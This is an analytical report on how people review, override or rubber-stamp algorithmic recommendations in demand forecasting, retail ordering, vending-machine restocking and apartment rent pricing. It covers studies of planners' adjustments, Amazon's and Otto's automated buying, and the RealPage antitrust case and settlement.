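An agent can also commit the company in a few steps. To buy the lasagnes, it could look up the stock, run a forecast, calculate the quantity and place the order. That is four steps, so an agent that stops after every fifth could place the order before anyone has looked. Oversight depends more on which step needs a person's approval than on how many steps come before it. "Intervention" is also ambiguous, since a user who types the next request has intervened but may not have checked anything.

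In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment. Some agents could read company systems but not change them, and engineers carried out their recommendations. In a few cases a second model scored the agent's answers, and experts checked those with low scores plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is a sensible addition to exception review because it can reveal errors in answers that the scoring model rated as safe.

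This evidence dates from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Companies may let today's much stronger models run longer. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could resolve more questions than another questionnaire would.

The table sorts the main figures by what they measure.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
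|---|---|---|
| RELEX | 54% want planners to decide on AI suggestions; 10% trust AI with critical decisions unreviewed | Preference |
| Zycus | 82% open to agents that negotiate | Preference |
| Zycus | 6% already use them | Reported use, with or without approval |
| Garro and colleagues | 7% got most value from agents or generative AI, among other uses | Perceived benefit |
| Gartner | 55% expect fewer entry-level hires | Expectation |
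| Walbert | About 90% see high potential in agents | Opinion |
| Zapier | 45% limit oversight to high-stakes work or have none | Reported policy, closest to settings |
| Plumb | 56% allow or are preparing unreviewed changes to live software | Settings and plans combined |
| Pan and colleagues | 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | Settings, as builders report them |

No row measures what reviewers do. It would be more useful to ask how many of last week's orders took effect without anyone opening them, and how long people spent on the others. The director could often answer from the planning software's logs instead of guessing. For now, the evidence on practice comes from the records of individual companies.

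### Forecasts for 2030

In its May document, BCG estimates that planners now spend 70 per cent of their effort running plans, 25 per cent resolving exceptions and 5 per cent improving the system. It expects those shares to be 30, 50 and 20 per cent by 2030, with agents planning and executing while people deal with exceptions. By 2035, it expects running plans to take only 5 per cent. These projections come from a consultancy that sells help with the transition.

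If BCG is right, most human approval in planning will soon consist of reviewing exceptions, and the quality of that review will depend heavily on the rule that picks them.

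## Demand forecasts and stock orders

The evidence on whether people improve on software is clearest for forecasts, because researchers can compare both the person's forecast and the software's with later sales. For orders, the evidence comes mainly from store records and from experiments that restricted some employees' right to override the software.

### Planners who change the forecast

The best-known study of forecast adjustment is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). It covers four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. In all four, software produced a statistical forecast for each product. People then decided whether to change it, generally in a meeting of forecasting, sales, marketing and production staff.

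How often planners changed the forecasts depends on which companies one counts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners about the same research, give an average of 75 per cent. But an early version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), lists 66,068 forecasts, of which planners changed only 19 per cent. Planners at the food manufacturer changed 92 per cent, and those at the other two manufacturers just over 60 per cent. The retailer supplied more than four fifths of the data, and its planners changed 14 per cent in one product group and 8 per cent in another. The 75 per cent figure is therefore roughly right only for the manufacturers.

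The retailer's low rate may be due more to workload than to trust. Its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to deal with every week, which leaves 22 seconds for each in a 40-hour week without meetings.

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the average error as a percentage of actual sales. For example, a forecast of 37 lasagnes when 30 sell is off by 23 per cent. At the manufacturers, the results depended heavily on whether planners had lowered or raised the forecast.

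| Manufacturers' forecasts | Error of the software's forecast | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by planners, average | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Lowered by planners, median | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Raised by planners, average | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Raised by planners, median | 20.2% | 17.6% |

Lowering the forecast reduced both the median and the average error. Raising it reduced the median error slightly but increased the average error, because some of the increases were far too large. About a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as sales were below even the software's original forecast, and another third were in the right direction but too large. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism that planners pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing, especially about promotions.

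Large adjustments were more reliable than small ones. Among the larger half of the increases, 74 per cent were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller half, which is little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong.

The same article exaggerates the benefit of banning upward adjustments. It says that adjustments lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban would have raised the gain to more than 20 points. The 20 points appear to be the improvement in only the forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 also covers the ones they raised. The figures in the early version imply that leaving the raised forecasts at the software's number would have produced an average gain of about nine points across both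 groups. That is still more than double the actual gain, but a ban would also stop planners from allowing for promotions that the software has no record of. Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban unrealistic for most companies.

The early version also covers the forecasts that planners left unchanged, which matter more for rubber-stamping. At the manufacturers, these had an average error of 60.5 per cent, while repeating the previous month's sales would have given 37.5 per cent. The median error was 13.6 per cent for the software and 22.2 per cent for repeating the previous month's sales. Most of the forecasts that people accepted were fairly good, then, but a few were very bad, and checking the latest sales might have exposed some of them. The same planners made thousands of changes to other forecasts, so frequent overrides don't guarantee that people catch the worst errors.

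The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much would sell. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550, for example, to have enough stock for all but the most extreme demand. They still called the result a forecast, so if ordering software treated it as one and added its own reserve, as in the lasagne example, the company would pay for two reserves against the same risk.

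### Why people keep adjusting

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, particularly large ones, usually improved them. Planners are usually allowed to adjust forecasts because they may have relevant information that the software lacks, but the researchers found only weak evidence that they were using such information well. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues.

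One such cue is random movement in the sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin observed that people in review meetings had an explanation for every rise and fall, and that they focused on the latest figures and ignored older ones. Feedback may not be enough to stop them. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, cited in the early version of the four-company study, people kept making unnecessary adjustments even though the screen showed that these reduced accuracy and were losing them money.

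People also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Feddersen notes in his review of the research that a change signals that a manager has reviewed the forecast. It can also make the manager look competent if nobody checks the results later. If a company treats unchanged forecasts as a sign of neglect, a planner can look diligent by making a small change, such as from 37 lasagnes to 38.

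Reviewers may also become less attentive as a meeting goes on. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people change more of the forecasts presented early and approve later ones with little scrutiny when they are tired. This is only an anecdote, but a company could test it by shuffling the order of products each month and checking whether the products discussed first still get more changes.

Written reasons would make it easier to tell useful adjustments from habitual ones. In a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American, 69 per cent said their company recorded the reason for every adjustment. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

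Another approach is to correct the planner's number afterwards. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them. For example, if planners' increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, a program could halve the next one. The planner would then supply information to the system instead of having the final word. Planners would need to know this, because someone who expects the program to halve their increase can double it.

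Screen design can also help, but users may not like the version that works best. Feddersen's experiment with Walmart sales compared a plain forecast with one broken down into trend, weekly cycle, yearly cycle and special events. People made fewer harmful adjustments when they could see the components. When they could also change each component separately, they made the most damaging adjustments of all. They were most satisfied with the plain forecast. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes handing the adjustments to a language-model agent that must support each change with evidence.

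### Orders that suit the store

A store manager can be right to order earlier than the forecast requires. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, the study of 19,417 combinations of product and store, found that managers at five supermarkets consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. If most tinned tomatoes sell at the weekend, software that keeps stock low will tend to schedule the delivery just before, when staff are already busy. A manager who brings the order forward to Tuesday carries a little more stock, but staff have time to shelve it.

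The software ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves might bring. Van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that managers were improving on the software by taking both into account. The pattern also varied with measurable factors for each product, such as how many days' sales were in a case and how much shelf space was available.

They then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied the same logic automatically. It drew on an old idea in management research that managers' decisions are sensible on average but erratic from day to day, so a rule fitted to those decisions can outperform the managers. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock. As with the Alibaba packers, the overrides showed the company a cost missing from its software.

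Other overrides are harder to defend. In the field experiment behind *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, store managers delayed orders the system recommended, placed orders when it recommended none, and inflated the quantities when they did follow it. Their compliance was lowest when the algorithm was most precise and highest when it was least precise, a pattern the researchers call the compliance trap. The researchers attribute this to managers trusting their own judgment for products with predictable demand and relying on the system when demand is hard to forecast, which is also when the system performs poorly.

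*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2020) describes a field experiment at a vending-machine business with a new algorithm for choosing which drinks to put in each machine. Workers were generally reluctant to follow its advice, but they were more willing when sales were volatile or when the algorithm included their own forecasts.

If these patterns are common, acceptance rates can mislead companies deciding which products to automate. In the compliance trap, people accept the worst recommendations most often, so a company that treats acceptance as a sign of quality might automate the products with the worst recommendations.

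### Ordering less after running out

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that users at an upmarket European chain were more likely to cut the system's proposed order when the product had just run out, although running out might seem a reason to order more. The researchers, Özdemir and Tenhiälä, studied packaged meat and chilled ready meals in three stores. Users followed 1,502 of 1,982 proposals (76 per cent) when the product had run out in the previous week, and 7,423 of 9,361 (79 per cent) when it had not.

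These acceptance rates are almost the same, but the overrides differ. When there had been no recent stockout, users cut 14.6 per cent of proposals and raised 6.1 per cent of them. When there had been one, they cut 20.7 per cent and raised 3.5 per cent.

Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this partly to censorship bias, the tendency to treat sales as demand even when an empty shelf has limited sales. Suppose the store sells six lasagnes on Thursday and nine on Friday, then runs out. The software estimates that ten more would have sold on Saturday and plans for 25 over the same days next week. The user sees sales of 15, thinks the proposal is far too big and cuts it. The shelf is then likely to empty again, producing another low sales figure that seems to justify the cut.

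Products that run out may differ from those that don't, so the raw comparison overstates the effect. After allowing for the size of the proposal, the price, the weather and other factors, the study estimates that a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points. Users made cuts in 8.6 per cent of all ordering decisions, including those where the system proposed ordering nothing, so 1.9 points is an increase of about a fifth. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a familiar number, was a stronger influence. Users were particularly likely to cut a proposal that was large compared with their orders over the past week.

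Censorship bias did more damage when it occurred, however. In the study, the chance of a stockout was 37 per cent after a cut that followed a recent stockout, and 15 per cent after other cuts. Part of this gap exists because some products are prone to running out, but cutting after a stockout still added to the risk when the model accounted for that. The users had little reason to want empty shelves, since their only variable pay was a bonus based on the store's annual profit.

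The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the software had blocked certain cuts. They used records from two other stores a year later, which included 842 cuts. A stockout followed 154 of them. They tested three rules: blocking cuts smaller than the average of eight units, blocking larger ones, and blocking any cut within a week of a stockout.

| Cuts blocked | Number | Followed by a stockout | Change in profit from extra sales | Change in cost of holding stock |
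|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Large | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The percentages in the last two columns have different bases. Profit per unit averaged 4.14 times the estimated cost of holding a unit, so in the study a 1 per cent rise in profit counts about four times as much as a 1 per cent rise in holding cost. With that weighting, blocking small cuts loses money, while blocking large ones is modestly profitable. Blocking cuts after a stockout brings in a little over four times what it costs and restricts only 15 per cent of the cuts.

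Even this rule would have blocked more harmless cuts than harmful ones, since 77 of the 128 reduced stock and were not followed by a stockout. The rule still pays because a missed sale costs more than a surplus meal. The simulation assumes that users wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the rule, but a user who couldn't cut Monday's order might cut Wednesday's by twice as much. It also leaves out customers who buy another ready meal when the lasagne has sold out, whose purchases would make stockouts less costly. Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest that a warning might be enough, since users could still act on real information about falling demand.

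Planners' cuts to forecasts usually helped, and most of the cuts in the supermarkets weren't followed by a stockout. The supermarket cuts that did harm were concentrated where the sales figures on the screen were misleading, and a company can identify those cases from its own stock records.

### Two overrides per machine

Limiting the number of overrides can work without anyone identifying the bad ones in advance. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*. They studied a major Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and sells 4,000 products, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to be allowed no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine.

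Free overrides reduced inventory by 1.95 per cent and sales by 1.19 per cent compared with no overrides. With the limit, overrides reduced inventory by 1.28 per cent and did not reduce sales.

For most retailers, free overrides on these terms would be a bad deal. Suppose a machine holds €1,000 of stock and sells €1,000 a week at a 30 per cent margin (invented figures). Losing 1.19 per cent of sales would cost about €3.60 a week, while holding €19.50 less stock would save about four cents a week if the money costs 10 per cent a year. Less waste would add to the saving, but it would have to add about €3.50 a week to cover the loss.

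The smaller number of overrides doesn't seem to fully explain why the limit reduced the damage. The limit preserved about two thirds of the reduction in inventory. If workers had made the same mix of good and bad overrides, only less often, they should also have caused about two thirds of the loss in sales, or 0.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the effect of the overrides themselves, and confirmed that workers with the limit chose better products to override.

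They call this selective filtering. Suppose a worker thinks that six products in a machine are overstocked. One sells mostly to students, and the college next door has just closed for the summer. Another has barely sold in weeks. The other four just look like a lot. A worker with unlimited overrides loses nothing personally by cutting all six, including the four that would have sold. With only two overrides, the worker has to choose, and will probably cut the two products there is a specific reason to cut.

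The limit works only if workers have some idea which of their hunches are best. People in other experiments were poor judges of their own accuracy, but a worker can be overconfident about all six products and still rank them correctly. Experienced workers benefited most, which would make sense if they are better at ranking. Gains were also larger for products with high incentives and those whose sales were still growing. In a simulation, tailoring the policy further increased the probability of a sale by 9.1 per cent, but the company has not yet tried this on real machines.

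The limit is easy to introduce, since the company doesn't have to redesign the algorithm or train anyone. But the number of problems varies, and a fixed limit doesn't adjust to it. If the office building around a machine closes for renovation, nearly every product in the machine will be overstocked, and two overrides won't be enough. A company could let workers exceed the limit if they give a reason. The experiment limited only downward overrides, and limiting upward ones might work differently.

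### New products and old ones

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' unrestricted overrides of a data-driven decision tool reduced profitability by an average of 5.77 per cent at an American car-parts retailer. The overrides increased profit on products in their growth stage but reduced it on mature and declining products.

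A likely reason is that the tool had less useful data on growing products. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, and demand will rise as those cars get older and need repairs. A merchant who knows how an earlier model's parts sold can anticipate that rise. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record contains most of the information needed for a forecast, so the merchant's changes mainly add errors.

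The vending-machine experiment also found larger gains for growing products. Since one company sells car parts and the other snacks and drinks, the pattern may hold quite widely. If so, a retailer would do better to let people override orders for new products and restrict overrides for established ones. Many companies may do the reverse, because buyers feel most confident about products they have known longest.

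People's advantage with new products may not last. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved a language model's orders mainly by spotting shifts in demand and allowing for seasons, the same kind of reasoning that made the model better than a classical ordering algorithm.

### Amazon takes its hands off the wheel

Some companies have gone further and stopped asking people to approve routine orders. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a field experiment that supports this, in which an algorithm had fewer stockouts and held less inventory than human buyers.

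The best-documented example is Amazon, where vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's products to buy, where to store them and what to pay. *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt in TheWrap from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how the company automated much of this work in an effort that began in 2012 as Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, said that textbook machine-learning methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what employees had bought.

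Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the vendor managers' software to help the managers make decisions. In 2015 it renamed the programme Hands off the Wheel and reversed the default, so that the system's decisions took effect unless somebody intervened. Senior managers set high targets for the share of actions taken without human involvement. Some manual interventions required approval from a category manager, a senior executive in charge of a product category.

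The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg story by Spencer Soper, describes the change from the employees' side. At first they could easily override the system. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could increase the order to meet demand that the algorithm hadn't forecast. Later, employees had to justify overriding the system, and the push for automation made them reluctant to override it.

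Requiring a reason for each override is sensible, and Fildes and Goodwin recommend it for forecasts. It discourages casual changes, much as the limit of two overrides did for vending-machine workers. But those workers could use both overrides without being judged for it, whereas at Amazon every override counted against a target. A manager who knew about an advertising campaign might still leave the order alone, because a missed target is visible and the manager can blame a stockout on the algorithm. The target also rewarded a high acceptance rate whether or not the orders were good.

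Former staff did not generally think the algorithm was worse than they were. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that it was "a better model", and other workers were glad to be rid of inventory spreadsheets. But Kwon told Kantrowitz that managers were gradually losing the job of deciding what to buy for big holidays. Another former employee recalled asking in a meeting whether staff were working themselves out of a job, and the presenter eventually conceded that people would be less involved.

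By 2018, suppliers offered short-term deals on Amazon's site through an online portal, which decided whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy. Several senior executives had left or moved to other roles, and Amazon had made a rare round of layoffs that year. Some former retail employees went to work for brands that sell on Amazon, and Kwon founded a company that helps brands do so. How much of this resulted from automated ordering is unclear, because Amazon was also merging the retail team with the team that ran its marketplace for outside sellers. Amazon told Bloomberg that it was adding automation across the company while creating jobs, and that it had more than 16,000 corporate vacancies.

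The two accounts agree on the main points but are not fully independent, since both quote Kwon and another former Amazon manager, Neil Ackerman. Neither gives the share of orders that people still changed or compares results before and after. Both rely mostly on people who had left Amazon by the end of 2019, so they are weak evidence for how its buyers work today.

### Otto's automatic buying

The German online retailer Otto used a system that bought around 200,000 items a month from other companies' brands "with no human intervention", according to *One German company's gamble on artificial intelligence* (2017), an Economist article reprinted by BusinessMirror. The system used about 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables, including searches on Otto's website and the weather, to predict what would sell within 30 days. According to the article, its predictions were 90 per cent accurate,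 and no person could have checked the variety of products, colours and sizes it ordered.

Surplus stock had fallen by a fifth, and Otto had not fired anyone as a result. The fall is encouraging, but it is a comparison over time at one company, which may have changed other things too. Otto also owned a stake in Blue Yonder, the firm that supplied the technology. The 200,000 items could be a large or small share of Otto's total purchases.

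The trade publication InternetRetailing reported that by the end of 2016 the Otto Group, which includes other brands such as Bon Prix, was producing more than 5 billion forecasts a year. The group used the system for automatic ordering and pricing, and had recently extended it to products supplied by other retailers. An executive there said the main benefit was shorter delivery times. At one second per forecast, a person would need about 160 years to review one year's output, so any human control has to come from guardrails, exception review or audits.

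More recent evidence about Otto is weaker. In an undated customer story, *AI makes Otto Group Supply Chains even stronger*, the software vendor paretos advertises "nearly fully automated forecasts" for several of the group's companies and more than ten active projects. This suggests that Otto has continued to automate, but paretos is promoting its own product, and buyers could still be approving the orders even if every forecast were automated.

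## Apartment rents

According to the US government, staff at many American apartment buildings had to justify overriding the software that recommended their rents, much as Amazon's buyers had to justify overriding the ordering system. They did this every morning, and gave their reasons to RealPage, the company that had sold their employer the software. By its own estimate, RealPage controls at least 80 per cent of the American market for such programs. In 2024 the Department of Justice and a group of states sued it, accusing it of helping competing landlords to align their rents. The amended complaint of January 2025, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes internal guidance, training material and testimony, so it covers the approval process in far more detail than a product manual would.

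RealPage settled with the federal government before trial without admitting these allegations. In a public statement, the company says its customers decide their own rents, "always have 100% discretion" to accept or reject recommendations, and are never punished for declining them.

### A property manager's morning

The allegations mainly concern two programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, used for about 3 million apartments. Every night the software recommended a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of apartments in one building with a similar size and number of rooms. It based the recommendations partly on confidential leasing data from competing buildings, which is why the case is about antitrust law. The property manager was supposed to review the recommendations by 9:30 a.m. and could accept each one, keep the previous day's rent, or override it with another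 figure.

A manager could quickly accept the recommended rents by approving all the floor plans at once. According to the government, the manager could not reject them all at once, and had to write "specific business commentary" for each floor plan where they kept the old rent or chose a different one. RealPage's instructions allegedly required a reason the model could not account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building, rather than just a preference for another price.

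The refusal and the reason then went to a RealPage employee called a pricing advisor, who put the agreed prices through within an hour. If the advisor disagreed, the matter went to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss. The regional manager was also brought in when the property manager wanted to move the rent in the opposite direction from the recommendation, for example by cutting it when the software recommended an increase. Some landlords used their own revenue managers instead of RealPage's advisors, but those employees had to pass a RealPage course with a written exam.

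If a building has 12 floor plans and each written reason takes two minutes (invented figures), refusing every recommended rent takes 24 minutes and may lead to a conversation with the boss, while accepting them all takes a few seconds. A manager who is sure a rent is wrong will probably still object, but one who only has doubts will probably let it go.

Requiring a reason makes some sense for landlords, since it can deter careless refusals. An advisory manager at RealPage described the escalation as part of a system of "checks and balances", and a client agreed that it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. But these checks applied only to refusals, so a manager who approved 12 bad recommendations without reading them would have had less trouble than one who correctly refused a single recommendation.

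The rule about reasons also allowed for managers who had information the model lacked, but not for managers who had a different goal, such as filling the building. In June 2023 a landlord with many apartments to fill complained that something in the model was "broken", because it wasn't cutting rents much in the busy summer season. RealPage allegedly explained that the software projected more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher rents. Landlords who used the advisory service had also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to match.

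### Auto-accept

Auto-accept removed the morning review for any recommendation within preset limits. By default, these were a change of 3 per cent in a day and 8 per cent in a week. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. They could also turn on partial acceptance, which applied a recommendation beyond the limit only up to the limit. With a daily limit of 4 per cent, a recommended increase of 5 per cent would raise the rent by 4 per cent.

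Take an apartment advertised at $2,000 a month, with the default limits and partial acceptance. Suppose demand is strong and the software recommends an increase of at least 3 per cent every day. If the weekly limit is measured from Sunday's rent, the week goes like this:

| Day | Rent with nobody looking | What stops it going higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | $2,000 | Starting point |
| Monday | $2,060 | Daily limit |
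| Tuesday | $2,121.80 | Daily limit |
| Wednesday | $2,160 | Weekly limit |
| Thursday to Saturday | $2,160 | Weekly limit |

A tenant who signs a one-year lease on Wednesday pays $1,920 more over the year than one who signed on Sunday. Without partial acceptance, Wednesday's recommendation would exceed the weekly limit and wait for a person to review it, and the rent would stay at $2,121.80.

Daily and weekly limits do little to contain increases over a longer period. After four weeks of maximum increases, the rent would be about $2,721, or 36 per cent higher, and no single change would have broken a limit. The settings permit this, but it is not a record of what happened in any building. Recommendations could also fall, and a landlord would have good reason to review the rent if nobody took the apartment at $2,721. But a landlord who wanted to be sure of noticing such a rise would also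 need a monthly limit or an alert.

In internal guidance, RealPage allegedly told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new customer started. Advisors were trained to suggest that landlords who didn't want it turn it on with limits of 0 per cent, a setting at which it never accepts a change. According to the government, the advisor would then only have to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. One training document described building trust until clients would let the feature run "with very wide parameters", which it equated with accepting all recommendations. Clients who were slow to widen the limits could expect what RealPage called an "accountability conversation".

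Starting with tight limits and loosening them is a reasonable way to automate if the results justify each step. Amazon, for example, simulated a year of past orders before it relied on its formulas. The government describes something closer to a sales technique, in which the vendor proposes each step and the landlord takes it because its trust has grown, which would happen even if nobody checked the results.

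### What counts as an acceptance

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final floor plan price was within 1 per cent of it. By that definition, landlords nationwide accepted on average 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The government also gives acceptance rates for wider tolerances.

| Tolerance | Final prices that count, if the recommendation is $2,000 | Share of final prices |
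|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

Under the narrowest tolerance for counting a rent as accepted, managers rejected more recommendations than they accepted, and under the widest they accepted nearly all of them. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reports two very different figures, each favorable to the side that gave it. RealPage says clients accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases, while the attorney general of Washington, D.C. claims landlords followed its suggested rents more than 90 per cent of the time. The attorney general's figure could be higher largely because it uses a wider tolerance or covers a different group of landlords.

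An acceptance rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review recommendations, and RealPage's is also a poor measure of how closely managers follow the software. Suppose the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 3 per cent, to $2,060, and the manager goes halfway, to $2,030. RealPage's measure counts this as a refusal because the new rent is 1.5 per cent below the recommendation. If this happens five days in a row, the measure shows five refusals, although the rent has risen to about $2,155. The government makes the general point that the measure misses partial acceptances and their cumulative effect.

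The wider tolerances have the opposite problem of counting some rejections as acceptances. If the software recommends $2,040 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000, the manager has rejected the whole increase, but the final price is within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation and so counts as an acceptance in the second and third rows. Most rents probably don't move by more than 5 per cent overnight, so a 5 per cent tolerance would count many outright rejections as acceptances. The 85 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence of influence than the government suggests.

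One RealPage employee thought the spread, the gap between the recommended and final price, was more useful than a count of acceptances. It gives more information about partial acceptances, but like the count, it doesn't show how much the recommendation changed the manager's price. If the software recommends $2,040 and the manager charges $2,000, the spread is $40 whether the manager had already planned to charge $2,000 or had planned on $1,960 and went up after seeing the recommendation. To distinguish the two cases, the landlord would need to know what the manager would have charged without seeing the software's number, so it helps to have reviewers write down their own figure first.

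Rejecting the software's recommended rents did not always favour renters. In the online chat of a user group meeting in May 2021, one participant wrote that the software had been too slow for about a third of the communities they managed, and that they were setting rents above its recommendations. Such a landlord would have a low acceptance rate while charging more than the software proposed.

RealPage's figure supports part of its defence. If managers departed from more than half of the recommendations by over 1 per cent, they were clearly able to refuse and often did. The written reasons and escalation may still have discouraged refusals, since the figure can't show how often managers would have refused if refusing had been as easy as accepting.

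### Unit prices after a refusal

Even when a manager refused a recommendation, the software still calculated the price of each apartment. The manager entered a price for the floor plan, and the software used it to calculate prices for every combination of move-in date and lease length. It adjusted for features such as the view, how long the apartment had been empty, and how many leases would end at the same time.

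Suppose the manager rejects the software's recommended rent of $2,060 and enters $2,000. If many of the building's leases already end next June, the software might then set the rent at $2,040 for a lease that also ends in June and $2,000 for one that ends in May (these figures are invented). The higher price steers renters away from June, so that the landlord doesn't have to fill many apartments at once. According to the government, this adjustment could only raise the rent.

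A setting called market seasonality made the software count competitors' expiring leases as well. The setting was optional, and one of the country's largest landlords used it at 98 per cent of its properties. The software also used confidential data to help calculate a threshold that influenced when the surcharges began, and landlords could not change that threshold. The government concludes that a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents influenced by its competitors' data. RealPage says that customers can remove such data from the software, according to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business.

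Leasing staff were told to quote the price the software had calculated for the renter's apartment, move-in date and lease length. The person who reviewed the recommendation in the morning had therefore approved an intermediate figure, and the renter could pay a different price that nobody had reviewed.

### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the terms, several of which correspond closely to the alleged design.

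| Alleged design | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each user must set the limits individually |
| A guardrail called the governor let increases through but held back some decreases | Limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, at a percentage the user chooses |
| Recommendations could go above the highest rent at comparable buildings, but not below the lowest | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |
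| Refusals needed a written reason and could go to the manager's boss | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede refusals |
| Advisors pressed landlords to accept | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or reward its own staff for getting it |

RealPage also had to stop using competing landlords' confidential data to generate recommendations, with limited exceptions. It may still train its models on that data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains these terms.

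A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, as Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) has "final" in its headline but "preliminary" in its summary. A later court filing shows that the approval was final, because the Department of Justice's July 2026 proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge defines the RealPage judgment as one already entered. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to the local station WSOC-TV in May that the state's own case was continuing.

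The judgment provides for a monitor, whom the government selects, the court approves and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and can interview staff, inspect the code and examine how the software sets prices. This arrangement has not yet produced public evidence about how managers review rents, and it may never do so. The monitor has 30 days to propose a work plan and must submit the first report six months after the government approves the plan. Even if the court had appointed a monitor on the day it approved the settlement, the first report might not have been due until January 2027. The reports also stay within the executive branch unless they are disclosed in legal proceedings or the law otherwise requires disclosure.

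The settlements with landlords deal mostly with data and the choice of software. Greystar manages over 820,000 apartments, according to Courthouse News. Its federal settlement received final approval on 2 March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million and, according to WSOC-TV, not to use RealPage to set rents. LivCor's federal settlement bars it from sharing sensitive data with other landlords, according to a Department of Justice notice. In June the judge entered LivCor's separate $7 million settlement with nine states (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). Under terms the Department of Justice has proposed, Willow Bridge would have to appoint a compliance officer, and would get a monitor if it used outside pricing software that had not been certified.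 These rules affect which recommendations reach a property manager, but they are not designed to make the manager examine those recommendations.

### What the rules leave to the landlord

The settlement makes it easier for a manager who has looked at a recommendation and disagrees with it to refuse it, but it doesn't require anyone to look. Auto-accept is still allowed, and a landlord who types in 3 and 8 per cent out of habit has set the limits individually. After that one decision, the rent can change every day without another. The ban on impeding refusals probably rules out the old system, in which managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to refuse them one at a time. However, the judgment doesn't mention bulk acceptance. RealPage could comply by adding a button that refuses everything at once, which would make it as easy to reject 12 recommendations unread as to accept them.

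The ban also applies to RealPage, not to landlords. Landlords may still use the software to record why their staff refused recommendations, and their regional managers may still demand an explanation for every refusal. Such records are useful if the landlord compares the reasons with what happened afterwards. If head office only uses them to see who refuses most, property managers face much the same pressure as before. It would be fairer to ask for reasons for a random sample of decisions, including acceptances.

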